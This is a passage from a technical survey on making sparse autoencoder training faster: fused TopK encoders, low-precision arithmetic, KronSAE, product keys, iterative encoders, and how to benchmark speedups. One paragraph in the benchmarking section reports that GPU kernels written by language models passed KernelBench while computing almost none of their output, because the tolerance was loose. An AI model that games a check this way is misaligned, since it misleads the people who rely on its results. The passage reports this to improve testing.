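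BatchTopK becomes just as simple after training, when a fixed threshold replaces the ranking. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), this threshold comes from statistics of the selections made during training. During training, a program could set a threshold slightly below the previous step's cutoff, test scores against it during the encoder product, and run an exact selection on the scores that pass. If too few passed, the program would have to repeat the product, which takes over a second in the example, whereas rereading stored scores takes only 82 milliseconds. The fused version should therefore use a lower threshold and a larger buffer than Prof-K to make retries very rare.

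Researchers in other fields use elementwise rules similarly. Saul, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Subzero matrix completion for sparse data analysis*, look for a simpler matrix that becomes a given sparse matrix when its negative entries are set to zero. One of their sparse matrices records the connections among 139,255 cells in a fruit fly's nervous system. The full dense product would take 78 gigabytes in four-byte numbers, so their algorithm works on smaller blocks. Custom GPU kernels sped it up by as much as 4 times in Python and over 10 times in MATLAB. These figures don't separate the effect of fusion from that of other optimizations.

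Another way to avoid the list is to divide the latents into k fixed groups and keep only the largest score in each, so that each group supplies one active latent. EleutherAI's library includes this as an experimental activation function called GroupMax. With 64 groups of 16,384 latents, a fused kernel goes through the 128 tiles of each group while holding one score and one index per token, then writes them out and starts the next group.

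However, GroupMax approximates TopK poorly. If the latents are arranged at random, the true top 64 fall into about 41 of the 64 groups, so GroupMax finds about 63% of those latents. It is better to treat GroupMax as a separate activation function and test the quality of the SAEs it produces.

More groups bring the result closer to TopK. With 1,024 groups of 1,024 latents, the kernel writes 1,024 candidates per token and a second kernel selects the best 64. The candidates for the whole batch take 0.8 gigabytes, and the average recall is about 97% under the same assumption of random order. This is the bucket method of *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* with its first stage fused into the encoder product. It needs the simplest GPU kernel of the TopK designs described here, because the kernel only has to track each group's maximum.

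### Fused encoders in SAE packages

EleutherAI's library includes a fused encoder, but "fused" can describe two different designs. One computes the scores and selects the latents in a single GPU kernel. The other puts the product, the selection and a sparse backward pass into one PyTorch function, which still launches separate kernels and stores the scores. The library's documentation doesn't make clear which design it uses. Its advice to split minibatches before the encoder suggests the second, since splitting would save much less memory if the scores were never stored. To check, one can widen the dictionary and measure whether peak memory in the forward pass grows by 2Bn bytes more than the weights account for.

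Flash-SAE's developer describes the first design, in which one Triton kernel computes the scores, selects the top k, and returns only their indices and values. The benchmark used an RTX 4070, a consumer GPU, with 1,024 tokens, d = 4,096, 65,536 latents and k = 64. The complete forward pass ran 1.78 times as fast as in PyTorch and used 25% less memory.

The developer calls the encoder's gains "modest" but gives no separate time for the encoder, and the gains may be close to zero. The encoder and decoder products in a dense forward pass are the same size, so a decoder that took almost no time would nearly double the speed even if the encoder stayed the same. Flash-SAE's decoder is reportedly fast enough to explain most or all of the 1.78× speedup. The estimate for d = 4,096 also predicts a small gain from the encoder, since moving the scores takes only 14% as long as the encoder's arithmetic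 on an H100.

The memory figure is better evidence that the kernel avoids the score table. In BF16, the two weight matrices take 1,074 megabytes, and the score table and the dense table Z take 134 megabytes each. Removing only Z would save 10%, while removing both tables would save 20%, which is closer to the reported 25%.

The fused kernel in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* combines the decoder with the loss and leaves the encoder unchanged. Its peak memory was 6,371 megabytes, nearly the same as the baseline's 6,370.

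No independent benchmark at a million latents appears to compare a fused SAE encoder with one that runs the product and selection separately. The developers' published figures stop at 65,536 latents. The closest measurements come from programs that solve a similar problem for other purposes.

### Routing tokens to experts

Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. To choose them, the model multiplies the token's vector by a matrix with one row per expert and keeps the highest scores. A TopK encoder performs the same operation with a matrix that has far more rows.

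Subho's *My 2 cents on Fusing GEMM + Top-K + Softmax on SM100* describes kernels that fuse these three steps on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200, to choose 4 of at most 128 experts. Blackwell keeps the results of a matrix product in a separate on-chip memory, which relieves some of the pressure on registers. In one version, each thread reads all the scores of one token, 32 at a time, and merges the top four of each group into a running top four. After four groups, it writes only the final four values and their positions.

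This version took about 28 microseconds for every problem size. For the largest, with 4,096 tokens, 128 experts and d = 2,048, a B200 could do the arithmetic in about 1 microsecond and read the inputs in about 2. Writing and rereading the scores in a two-byte format would add about a quarter of a microsecond. Starting the kernel therefore takes most of the time, as Subho also concludes. Subho's table shows speedups of 3.8 to 6.3 times over ordinary PyTorch, although the text gives 3.5 to 8.5. These gains come mainly from launching one kernel instead of several, so a step that lasts over a second would hardly benefit.

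The method for tracking positions doesn't scale directly either. The kernel stores each expert's index in the lowest bits of its score, so that the sort moves both together. For 128 experts, the index takes 7 of the 23 mantissa bits in a 32-bit float. For a million latents it would take 20, leaving only 3 for the score and making the ranking inaccurate. A kernel for a wide SAE could use those bits only for the position within a tile and store the tile's index separately, but this would use more registers.

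Subho's other version selects the experts on the chip but still writes a full table of results, with zeros for the experts not chosen, so fusing the selection does not reduce the output. With 2,048 tokens and 128 experts, this table takes 1 megabyte, compared with 48 kilobytes for the list of selected experts.

That version builds on CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library for writing custom matrix multiplications, which lets a programmer attach extra operations to a tuned multiplication. CUTLASS already had a fused top-k operation for the H100's generation. On Blackwell it ran without an error but gave wrong results, and Subho had to rewrite it. A change in how threads share a tile had put each score in a list of its own, so every score passed the top-k selection. The benchmarks also show the risk of replacing cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of ready-made matrix routines. PyTorch's compiler made the routing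 slower than uncompiled PyTorch in every test, which Subho attributes to the compiler replacing cuBLAS with a Triton multiplication that is slower at these small sizes.

### A map with a million units

A self-organizing map arranges data on a two-dimensional grid. Each grid cell, or unit, has a prototype vector, and training repeatedly finds the units whose prototypes are closest to each input. *A Feature-Major Codebook for Memory-Efficient Sparse-Binary Self-Organizing Maps* (Amos, 2026) builds such maps for 29.9 million medical articles. The search scores every unit for every article and keeps the best two, so it resembles an SAE encoder with k = 2. Each article has about 11 nonzero features out of 30,766, so the search needs much less arithmetic than a dense encoder.

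Amos compared a fused search with an unfused one, which writes the scores to memory and reads them back. The table breaks down the time the unfused search took for one pass over the training articles, with 65,536 units on an RTX 4090.

| Kernel | Data moved (terabytes) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and write the scores | 10.27 | 15.4 |
| Read the scores and find the best units | 3.57 | 47.3 |

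Reading the scores back accounted for 75% of the time but only 26% of the traffic. The fused search took 41.6 seconds in total, compared with 63.8 seconds for the unfused search, even though it moved 37% more data.

Most of the reading time came from a badly arranged kernel, so this is weaker evidence for fusion than it looks. Amos had written the kernel with one thread per article, so neighbouring threads read numbers that were far apart in memory. After submitting the paper, Amos rewrote the kernel to coalesce the reads, and it ran 12.5 times as fast. At that speed, reading the scores would take about 4 seconds, or 20% of the search. The whole unfused search would take about 19 seconds, less than half as long as the original fused search (arithmetic).

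Amos then tuned the fused search as well, with changes that included using a different tile size, grouping similar articles together, and dividing the units so that the working data fit in the cache. This made the complete training run 4.2 times as fast as with the tuned unfused version. Which design was faster thus depended on how well Amos had tuned each one, and a comparison of fused and unfused SAE encoders could also mislead if one were better tuned than the other.

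The original fused kernel's speed was limited by waiting for data, and it reached neither the memory bandwidth nor the peak arithmetic rate. It used 121 registers per thread, which limited each processor to a third of the threads it can hold, even though it kept only two units per article. An SAE kernel with k = 64 would have to store 32 times as many candidates for each token.

At 262,144 units, the unfused version ran out of memory on the 24-gigabyte card because of two large buffers for updating the prototypes and a wasteful setup step. The score table wasn't the cause, since processing fewer articles at a time had already reduced it to a few hundred megabytes. Once Amos replaced the buffers and the setup step, the unfused version ran at that size, but it took about seven times as long as the tuned fused version.

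Amos also trained a map of 1,048,576 units with the fused search on an H200, a GPU with 141 gigabytes of memory. The map is as wide as the million-latent example, so a fused search can run at this scale, at least with sparse inputs and k = 2. Amos did not run an unfused version at that size, so this run does not measure the speedup from fusing.

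## Making the encoder product itself cheaper

Sparse kernels, faster selection and fusion all leave the encoder's arithmetic unchanged. In the million-latent example, the encoder product takes 1,137 of the step's 1,455 milliseconds at peak speed. Using less precise numbers can shorten it while leaving the SAE almost unchanged. Scoring fewer latents for each token, or building many scores from a smaller set of shared directions, can also shorten it, but these methods change the SAE more.

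### Less precise numbers

An H100 can do about 67 trillion operations per second in ordinary four-byte arithmetic, 990 trillion in BF16 and about 1,980 trillion in FP8, a format with one byte per number. A lower-precision format makes the encoder faster by a constant factor, but the operation count stays at 2Bnd, so doubling the dictionary's width still doubles the time.

The constant factor can still be large. A program that computes its matrix products in FP32 could run them up to 15 times as fast by switching to BF16, a larger gain than all the sparse kernels provide. Going from BF16 to FP8 would cut the encoder's time in the example to 569 milliseconds and make the whole step 1.6 times as fast.

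BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, and the usual FP8 format for weights and activations keeps four. Rounding therefore changes a number by up to 0.4% in BF16 and up to 6% in FP8. These errors mostly cancel over a sum of 4,096 products. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution, rounding both inputs gives each score an error whose standard deviation is about 0.002 in BF16 and 0.04 in FP8.

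Errors this small matter only for latents near the selection boundary. With k = 64, the scores near the cutoff are dense enough that FP8 would swap about four of a token's 64 latents for others. BF16 would swap about one latent in every four tokens, if the program keeps the finished scores in four bytes. (Both numbers are calculations from the normal distribution, and a trained SAE's scores may be less crowded at the boundary.)

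A swapped-in latent has nearly the same score as the one it replaces, so the reconstruction error probably changes little. But the selection errors are partly systematic, because rounding a latent's weights slightly changes its direction, and that change is the same for every token until the weights are updated. Some latents will therefore be selected a little too often and others too rarely. With JumpReLU, a latent near its threshold can switch on or off without another taking its place, so the average number of active latents can drift.

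The optimizer still needs the weights in their original precision, because a BF16 weight doesn't change if an update is smaller than about 0.2% of its value. The program should therefore keep the weights in four bytes each and round a copy for the product. Rounding the encoder to FP8 takes about 6 milliseconds in the example.

An "8-bit" option in an SAE package may apply only to the language model, not the encoder. The example command in EleutherAI's library loads the language model in 8-bit precision to save memory and leaves the SAE unchanged.

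### Cheap screening and exact rescoring

FP8 scores can also serve as a first screen. The program keeps the 128 highest-scoring latents for each token, recomputes their scores in BF16, and selects the final 64. Under the normal distribution, the 128th score is about 0.17 below the 64th, more than four times the typical FP8 error, so a latent that belongs in the top 64 would almost never be left out of the 128. Gathering 128 directions per token takes 41 milliseconds, a small part of the 569 saved. The selected latents also get accurate values, and the backward pass is unchanged.

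Screening with shorter vectors takes even less compute, but it works badly if the shortening is random. If the program projects the activations and the encoder directions onto the same 1,024 random directions, a quarter of the original 4,096, the error in each score is about 1.7, compared with 0.04 for FP8. The shortlist would then need about 29,000 of the million latents to catch even half of those at the boundary, while gathering is faster than the dense product only up to about 3,500 latents. A learned projection could do better if the activations vary mainly along a few directions, though rare features may well lie outside those.

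### Searching an index

A TopK encoder finds the k rows of its weight matrix that have the largest dot products with the activation vector. This problem is called maximum inner-product search, and the activation vector is the query. Search engines solve the same problem over millions of stored vectors, using an index to avoid comparing the query with every vector. A common index groups the vectors into clusters. The program compares the query with the centre of each cluster, then scores only the vectors in the most promising clusters.

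For a single token, most of the time goes into reading the encoder, so skipping most of the dictionary saves nearly all of that time. In a batch, the dense product reuses each weight for every token, but a search selects rows separately for each token. Suppose an index has 1,024 clusters of 1,024 latents and each token searches 64 clusters. Each token then needs only 6% of the dictionary, but gathering those rows separately for every token would take about 21 seconds, eighteen times as long as the dense product.

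A program can recover the reuse by looping over clusters instead of tokens. For each cluster, it lists the tokens that need it, about 8,000 on average in the example, and runs one small dense product. The arithmetic then takes about 72 milliseconds, and copying the token vectors into place takes at least 40 more. Clusters needed by more tokens would take longer, so the real gain would be smaller than in this estimate.

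Finding the right clusters is the harder problem. In an ordinary search, the best matches tend to resemble one another and so share a cluster. But a token's active latents stand for different features of the text, and 64 of them may lie in 64 different clusters. A cluster's centre is also a poor guide to its members unless they point in similar directions. The mean of 1,024 random directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 with each of them.

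The index also goes out of date during training, because the encoder changes at every step. Reassigning every latent to its nearest centre takes as much arithmetic as encoding 1,024 tokens. That is less than 1% of the arithmetic for encoding a batch of 131,072 tokens, but a quarter of it for a batch of 4,096. Graph indexes, which link each vector to its neighbours, are harder to update.

Between rebuilds, a latent that has moved away from its cluster drops out of the searches that should find it. It then gets no gradient from those tokens, so the reconstruction loss can't correct it, and it may die. The auxiliary loss could revive it, but that loss needs the scores of dead latents, which the search doesn't compute. Anyone training an SAE this way should therefore measure recall separately for rare latents.

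### Product keys

Product key memory builds the index into the model, so the index can't go stale. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) traces the method to work by Lample and colleagues in 2019. Each latent is a pair (i, j), and its score for a token is u_i + v_j, where u and v are two short lists of scores computed for that token. The k largest sums can only involve the k largest entries of each list, so the program selects the top k of each list, adds them in all k² combinations, and selects the top k sums. With a million latents, the encoder computes 2 × 1,024 scores instead of 1,048,576, and with k = 64 it ranks 4,096 candidates.

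EleutherAI tested this encoder in skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output, on the small language model SmolLM 2 135M. The runs used 0.3 billion tokens and three layers. A transcoder with product keys could have up to four times as many latents as an ordinary one and still train faster, but it needed the extra latents because its reconstruction was worse at equal width. The widest product-key models, with 512 times as many latents as input dimensions, trained more slowly than ordinary models that had lower error.

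Some of that slowdown came from limited memory, since the widest models fit on the GPU only with a batch of 2 texts instead of 32. The training schedule may also have hidden some of the benefit, because k started at four times the input dimension. That is more than either shortlist contains at these widths, so the shortlists could not have excluded anything at first.

Automatic explanations of the product-key latents scored slightly higher than explanations of ordinary latents. But the method wasn't faster at equal error in every layer, and the training curves suggested that more data would not close the reconstruction gap. EleutherAI was unsure whether the method was worth using.

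Switch SAEs send each input to one of several smaller encoders, and they reconstruct it less accurately than an ordinary SAE of the same width.

### KronSAE

Product keys build the whole dictionary from two lists. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) instead splits the dictionary into h small groups, called heads. Each head has p base directions and q extension directions (m and n in the paper's notation). Every pairing of a base with an extension in the same head is a latent, so there are n = hpq latents. The encoder multiplies the activation vector by only the h(p + q) shared directions.

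If u is the score of the base and v that of the extension, the latent's score is

mAND(u, v) = √(uv) if u and v are both positive, and 0 otherwise.

The name refers to the logical AND, because a latent can be active only when both of its parents are. The square root keeps the scores on the same scale as the parents, so if both parents double, the latent doubles too.

A head with two bases and three extensions has six latents and needs five dot products. Suppose the bases score 4 and 1 and the extensions score 9, 4 and −1:

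| | Extension 1: 9 | Extension 2: 4 | Extension 3: −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1: 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Base 2: 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

TopK then selects from these six scores as usual, keeping the 6 and the 4 when k = 2. The decoder is also standard, with a separate direction for each latent.

A dense encoder takes 2dn operations per token and KronSAE's takes 2dh(p + q), so

KronSAE encoder / dense encoder = 1/p + 1/q

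Kurochkin and colleagues examine one configuration closely, on Gemma-2-2B with d = 2,304 and 16,384 latents. It has p = q = 4, and therefore 1,024 heads:

| Per token or in total | Dense encoder | KronSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Directions scored | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| Encoder weights | 37.7 million | 18.9 million |
| Operations in the product | 75.5 million | 37.7 million |
| Multiplications and square roots for mAND | none | 32,768 |

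The decoder keeps its 37.7 million weights, so the SAE as a whole shrinks by a quarter.

With p = 1, the ratio is 1 + 1/q, so KronSAE scores slightly more directions than a dense encoder and saves no computation. The paper describes this setting as on par with TopK across layers. The other settings save computation but lose a little accuracy.

### How much of the step KronSAE saves

In the million-latent example, setting p = q = 4 would halve the time for the encoder product to 569 milliseconds. A straightforward program then computes all million latent scores from the shared ones, writes them to memory and reads them back for selection. Including this memory traffic, a step would take about 970 milliseconds, which is 1.5 times as fast as before.

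The program can find the top k latents without computing every score. The best latent in a head combines its best base with its best extension, and only the k heads whose best latents score highest can contain any of the top k. For each token, the program can rank the 65,536 heads by their best latent, score the 16 latents in each of the top 64 heads, and select from those 1,024. The result is exact apart from ties, and the step falls to about 810 milliseconds, making it 1.8 times as fast.

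The simplified code printed in the paper does neither of these things. It computes every latent score, runs `torch.topk` on them, writes the result into a dense matrix and decodes densely. A TopK SAE written this way has five dense products in each training step, since the printed code doesn't subtract a bias before encoding. With p = q = 4, KronSAE halves two of them, the encoder's forward pass and its gradient, which removes 20% of the operations. The factorization removes a much larger share in a program that already has sparse kernels.

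Kurochkin and colleagues also timed complete training steps and found that KronSAE's step time grew more slowly with d than a TopK SAE's, though they show these times only in a plot. In an earlier version of the paper, under the same title, Laptev, Gavrilov and Balagansky (2025) presented KronSAE mainly as a way to save memory and compute. In the later version, Kurochkin and colleagues put interpretability first and call the savings an additional benefit.

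### Reconstruction and interpretability

Kurochkin and colleagues tested reconstruction on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 to 65,536 latents and 250 million tokens per run. They measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. KronSAE could cut the encoder's operations by more than 40% while explained variance fell by less than 1%. Each KronSAE result is the best of several combinations of h and q, which a TopK SAE doesn't need to tune, so a researcher who picks one combination in advance may do slightly worse. The gap to TopK narrowed as dictionaries widened, which is encouraging for million-latent dictionaries, but those are sixteen times wider than the widest one tested.

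The activation function matters as well:

| Explained variance | 32 active | 50 active | 64 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.852 |
| KronSAE with TopK | 0.814 | 0.840 | 0.853 |
| JumpReLU | 0.813 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| KronSAE with JumpReLU | 0.790 | 0.817 | 0.828 |

KronSAE costs nothing here with TopK but about two points with JumpReLU.

The interpretability tests used SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on a billion tokens. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples, then used it to predict where the latent was active. When p was at least 2, KronSAE's explanations scored as well as the baseline's or better, and the scores rose with p. On Gemma-2-2B, KronSAE also tended to reduce feature absorption, in which a general latent such as "starts with L" fails to fire on "Lion" because a more specific latent fires instead.

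### What the factorization assumes

KronSAE assumes that many features combine a broad feature with a qualifier, and that related combinations tend to occur together. Some heads fit this description. One base responded to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual concepts. It gave a latent for geographical divisions when paired with an extension for regional terms, and a latent for "-like" when paired with an extension for comparisons. But pairing it with an extension for specific names gave a latent for medical terms for steroids and hormones, which is not an intersection of what the base and the extension respond to.

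The exact constraint is that, for any two bases and two extensions with positive scores, the products of opposite corners in the table are equal, as in 6 × 2 = 4 × 3. So if only latents (1, 1) and (2, 2) should be active for a token, at least one of (1, 2) and (2, 1) scores at least as high as the lower-scoring of the two that should be active. Unless there is a tie, TopK can't select that pair without also selecting a third latent, a restriction that an ordinary encoder doesn't have.

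Training doesn't spread features over the heads at random. If it did, such conflicts would be rare, because there are thousands of heads and only 64 active latents. Kurochkin and colleagues found that features correlated in a TopK SAE share a KronSAE head far more often than chance would predict. This is harmless when the features form real combinations, but a problem when they just often occur together. Larger p and q save more compute but put more latents in each head, where they can conflict. This agrees with the finding that more heads give better reconstruction.

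### The case for an encoder that computes more

The methods so far try to match the ordinary encoder with less computation, but some researchers think that standard is too low. For token 2 of the small example, TopK keeps latents 1 and 4, although latent 1 alone reproduces the input exactly. This happens because a single product computes latent 4's score without considering whether latent 1 already accounts for the input.

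O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, define the amortisation gap as the difference between the encoder's output and the best sparse solution. They prove that an encoder made of one linear map and a fixed nonlinearity can't close this gap if it has to handle every combination of a few active features. The linear map computes the scores from an activation vector with d numbers, so the scores can vary in only d independent ways, too few to separate all the combinations. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the gap as the trade-off for a fast encoder.

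The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap. O'Neill and colleagues found large gains from more elaborate encoders for little extra compute in synthetic tests, most of which used 16 features in 8 dimensions with 3 active. On GPT-2, encoders with a hidden layer gave more interpretable features than ordinary ones. A more expressive encoder doesn't always take more operations. When n is large, an encoder with a hidden layer of w units takes about w/d times as many operations as the dense encoder, so it takes fewer when w is less than d. KronSAE is also nonlinear before the selection and takes fewer operations than the dense encoder.

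*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* removes the encoder. Its method, BeFOND, starts with a guess for every latent, reconstructs the activation vector, and adjusts all the latents based on the remaining error. Training repeats the reconstruction and adjustment 16 times on average, and each repetition takes two dense products of the encoder's size. The paper also proves that a latent computed from one projection of the input can't in general equal the true probability that its feature is present. The proof doesn't cover TopK, because whether TopK keeps a latent depends on all the other scores.

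The paper gives these times for about a million training tokens on eight H200 GPUs, measured once for each model:

| Latents | BeFOND (seconds) | BatchTopK (seconds) | Mean-field (seconds) | BeFOND / BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 33.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| 65,536 | 119.0 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 12.9 |
| 131,072 | 234.7 | 17.9 | 19.9 | 13.1 |
| 524,288 | 989.3 | 70.1 | 78.3 | 14.1 |

The ratio would be much worse against an optimized SAE. The BatchTopK models stored each number in four bytes. By calculation, six dense products at the widest setting would take about 27 seconds in ordinary four-byte arithmetic but less than 2 seconds in BF16. The mean-field baseline is also iterative, with 20 rounds per token, but it took hardly longer than BatchTopK. It ran in JAX, a different library, which probably used a faster number format for its products.

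In return, BeFOND learned better features by the paper's measures. After training on 50 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations, a classifier limited to one of BeFOND's 524,288 latents averaged 78.9% accuracy over 113 tasks, compared with 77.3% for BatchTopK. In a test of changing one attribute of an entity without affecting the others, BeFOND scored 0.827 and BatchTopK scored 0.748.

The paper also emphasizes that BeFOND matched a released Gemma Scope SAE on the classification test after about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of that SAE's training data. BatchTopK nearly matched the same SAE after 50 million tokens. At the measured speeds, BatchTopK takes about an hour to train on those 50 million tokens, while BeFOND takes about 1.6 hours for its 6 million, so using less data doesn't save time on this test. BeFOND's advantage is that it reached scores the BatchTopK runs didn't,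 though training it on 50 million tokens takes nearly 14 hours.

Better inference may not be enough without a better dictionary. The same paper cites controlled experiments in which Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced an SAE's encoder with an iterative method but kept its dictionary. This did not close the gap in recovering the true features, and they identified dictionary learning as the bottleneck.

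The program could also combine a faster encoder with a more careful one, using FP8 or KronSAE to find 128 candidates per token and then adjusting only those candidates to account for their overlaps. In the example with a million latents, gathering the candidates' directions and computing their dot products with one another would take about 60 milliseconds, 5% of the dense encoder's time. For token 2, solving for latents 1 and 4 together gives 5 and 0, which removes the error. On a real model, this correction can't recover a feature that the first pass missed, and it would improve the dictionary only if it were part of training.

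## Measuring a speedup and judging a reported one

The earlier sections estimate step times by assuming peak rates, but most published step times are several times longer. A programmer who installs a new kernel therefore has to measure the speedup, and a careless measurement can be off by more than the speedup.

### Checking the results before timing them

A kernel that skips part of its work will look fast. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, tested kernels that language models had written for the KernelBench benchmark. One was scored as 283 times faster than PyTorch, though it filled in only 0.3% of its output. It passed because KernelBench allows any BF16 result within 0.01 of the reference, and the correct values were about 0.0000025, so an output of all zeros would also have passed.

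Weight gradients in an SAE can be just as small. If the loss averages the squared error over 4,096 tokens and 2,304 dimensions, a reconstruction error of 1 produces a gradient of about 0.0000002, so a backward kernel that did nothing could pass the same test. Agarwal and colleagues instead divide the error by the size of the reference. They require the overall error to be below 2% and the largest single error to be below 5% of the largest output.

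For an SAE, the test should also compute the relative error for each latent separately, because frequent latents dominate the overall error and can hide a kernel's mistakes on rare ones. A quick first check is that the number of latents with a nonzero decoder gradient matches the number active in the batch.

The two models being compared must start from the same weights. Agarwal and colleagues forgot to reset the random seed between building the two models, so three correct kernels appeared to have errors of 140%.

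Comparing two programs can't reveal a mistake that they share. *What Irregularity Costs* (Korolev, 2026) compared versions of a 3D reconstruction program in three languages. All of them had the same half-cell error in position, so their results agreed, and only a test on a sphere of known radius exposed the error. For an SAE, the two-token example worked out earlier can serve as this test, because its gradients are known exactly.

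The example script in T-Tech's *Flex SAE Kernels*, the model card of the *flex sae* package, runs the backward pass but compares only the loss with the reference, so it would not catch a wrong gradient. The package does have separate tests for numerical agreement. The script also picks active latents uniformly at random. Real activations make a better benchmark, because some latents in a trained SAE are active on thousands of tokens, and those are the ones that slow down a weight-gradient kernel.

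### Timing a kernel

PyTorch queues kernels without waiting for the GPU, so a timer that stops when the function returns may measure only the time needed to queue the work. PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* therefore warns that timings without synchronization are inaccurate. *How to Accurately Time CUDA Kernels in Pytorch* (Atkins and MacLeod, 2023) recommends CUDA events, which are timestamps that the GPU records when it reaches them in the queue. The program reads them after the GPU has finished.

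The first few calls are slow because PyTorch may still be compiling code, loading kernels and reserving memory. Untimed warm-up calls remove this cost, but the benchmark can bring it back by accident. T-Tech's script returns PyTorch's spare memory to the driver after each timed call, so later calls must request memory again while the clock is running. The PyTorch version needs far more temporary memory than the fused kernel and probably loses more time this way. (T-Tech may have used a different script for its published timings.)

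Repeated calls can also make a kernel look too fast by leaving its data in the cache. A decoder with 16,384 latents and d = 768 takes 25 megabytes in BF16, which fits in an H100's 50-megabyte cache. In real training, other work would replace much of that data between uses. Overwriting the cache before each call avoids this error. Tests of complete training steps don't need the overwrite, since each step starts with the cache as the previous step left it, as in real training.

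The GPU's clock speed also varies. In one of Korolev's sessions it rose from 1,575 to 2,842 megahertz, so whichever version ran later would have had an advantage. Korolev therefore alternates the versions and changes which one runs first. Fixing the clock below its maximum also helps, though the GPU may still slow down to prevent damage.

No other job should use the GPU during the timing. A second job once made one of Korolev's kernels take 4.455 milliseconds instead of 0.044. Another test gave 0.047 milliseconds in one run of the benchmark and 0.060 in each of three later runs, so repeating calls within a single run isn't enough. Extra repeats of the timed loop add little time. In a typical benchmark command that *KREX* (2026) examined, the loop took 0.22 of 2.6 seconds, and most of the rest went on start-up and compilation.

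The following procedure compares two complete training programs:

```
give both versions the same weights and inputs
compare their outputs and gradients, and stop if they differ
run 10 untimed steps of each version
wait for the GPU
repeat 100 times:
    for each version, changing which goes first:
        record a start event
        run one training step
        record an end event
wait for the GPU
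report the median and the spread for each version

for each version, alone on the GPU:
    reset the peak-memory counter
    run one training step
    report the peak
```

If two very wide SAEs do not fit in memory together, the programmer can alternate short runs of each, with a new warm-up before every run.

### Timing the whole step

The same method works for each of the six products, for selection and for the optimizer. Timing them separately shows which part to improve. If the times add up to much less than the measured step time, the GPU is probably waiting for the CPU or for data, and a faster kernel won't help much.

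A kernel's time should include any preparation that only this kernel needs. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) gives AI coding agents a checklist for improving kernels, and one item is whether any time is spent outside the kernel, for example on building its metadata. In an SAE, this preparation includes sorting the active latents for the weight gradients and building the lists for JumpReLU. Another item is whether a gain holds for the sizes used in practice as well as for powers of two. Gemma-2-2B, for example, has d = 2,304, which a Triton kernel must round up to 4,096 if it loads a whole direction as one block.

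*KernelFoundry* (2026) found that timing the backward pass through PyTorch's automatic differentiation added significant overhead to the kernel's own time. A measurement of the kernel's speedup should exclude that overhead, but a measurement of training speedup should include it, because every training step incurs it.

A step runs from the forward pass to the weight update. If the program accumulates gradients over several batches, it updates the weights less often, so time per token is a fairer measure than time per step. Anyone reporting a benchmark should also say whether the step includes running the language model and computing the auxiliary loss.

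Peak memory has to be measured separately because it depends on what the program holds at the worst moment of the step. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a report by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes training SAEs in eleven combinations of number formats. At first, all eleven ran out of memory at the same width. A few small quantities, such as biases, were still in four-byte format, and combining them with the widest table converted the whole table to four bytes. Fixing this reduced peak memory from 42.72 to 22.46 gibibytes.

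A smaller format can increase peak memory. At 1,048,576 latents, storing Adam's averages in four bits used up to 77.25 gibibytes, compared with 45.54 for eight bits, because the library expanded both averages to full size during the update.

To interpret a speedup, a reader needs B, d, n, k, the number formats and the GPU. The ratio n/k determines how much sparsity can reduce the arithmetic, B determines the optimizer's share of the time, and d determines the share spent moving the scores. The GPU determines how fast arithmetic is relative to memory traffic. The stored weights, the products and the optimizer's averages can all use different formats, so reporting only "BF16" may not be enough.

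### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a program can't save more time than that part took. If the part takes a fraction s of the step and becomes σ times as fast, then

speedup of the step = 1 / (1 − s + s/σ)

This is Amdahl's law. Even if σ is infinite, the speedup is at most 1 / (1 − s), which is the formula used for the ceilings in the Prof-K table.

*Flash-SAE* shows how much the choice of s matters. Its developer reports a decoder 13.6 times as fast as PyTorch's but a forward pass only 1.78 times as fast. If the encoder's speed didn't change, the decoder must have taken 47% of the original forward pass, close to the half expected when both products are dense.

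The decoder's forward pass is a much smaller part of training. The benchmark used 1,024 tokens, d = 4,096 and 65,536 latents. At an H100's peak rates, each of the six dense products would take about 0.56 milliseconds, moving the scores 0.08, and Adam 4.5. The step would take about 7.9 milliseconds, of which the decoder's forward pass is 7%. Making it 13.6 times as fast gives

1 / (1 − 0.07 + 0.07/13.6) = 1.07

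so the step gets only 7% faster. If the kernels also made the decoder gradient, the latent gradient and the encoder gradient 13.6 times as fast, the step would be 1.35 times as fast. The developer says the package makes each training run "nearly 2×" faster, but reports no training-step time. With this batch size on an H100, even reducing all four products to zero would give only 1.39. A larger batch would raise that limit by spreading the optimizer's cost over more tokens.

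The gain is smaller still for a program that already decodes sparsely. In the million-latent example, the decoder's gather takes about 20 of the step's 1,455 milliseconds, so making it 13.6 times as fast would shorten the step by 1.3%.

The 13.6x speedup may not carry over to other hardware. The benchmark ran on an RTX 4070 with k = 64, a density of 0.098%. On an H100, where the break-even density is 0.34%, the expected decoder speedup at that density is about 3.5x (0.34 / 0.098). The RTX 4070 may have less matrix throughput relative to its bandwidth than the H100, or PyTorch's dense product may have run well below peak. Either would make the measured speedup larger than it would be against a well-tuned dense product on an H100.

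### Fifty-six times fewer operations, 2.9 times the speed

ByteDance's *Cross-Layer TopK* reports a complete training step up to 2.9 times as fast as its baseline. The times are for a transcoder with 36 layers of 32,768 latents on 128 GPUs, with 8,192 tokens per batch and an average of 10 active latents per layer:

| Arrangement | Step (seconds) | Computation (seconds) | Communication (seconds) | Speedup |
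|---|---|---|---|---|
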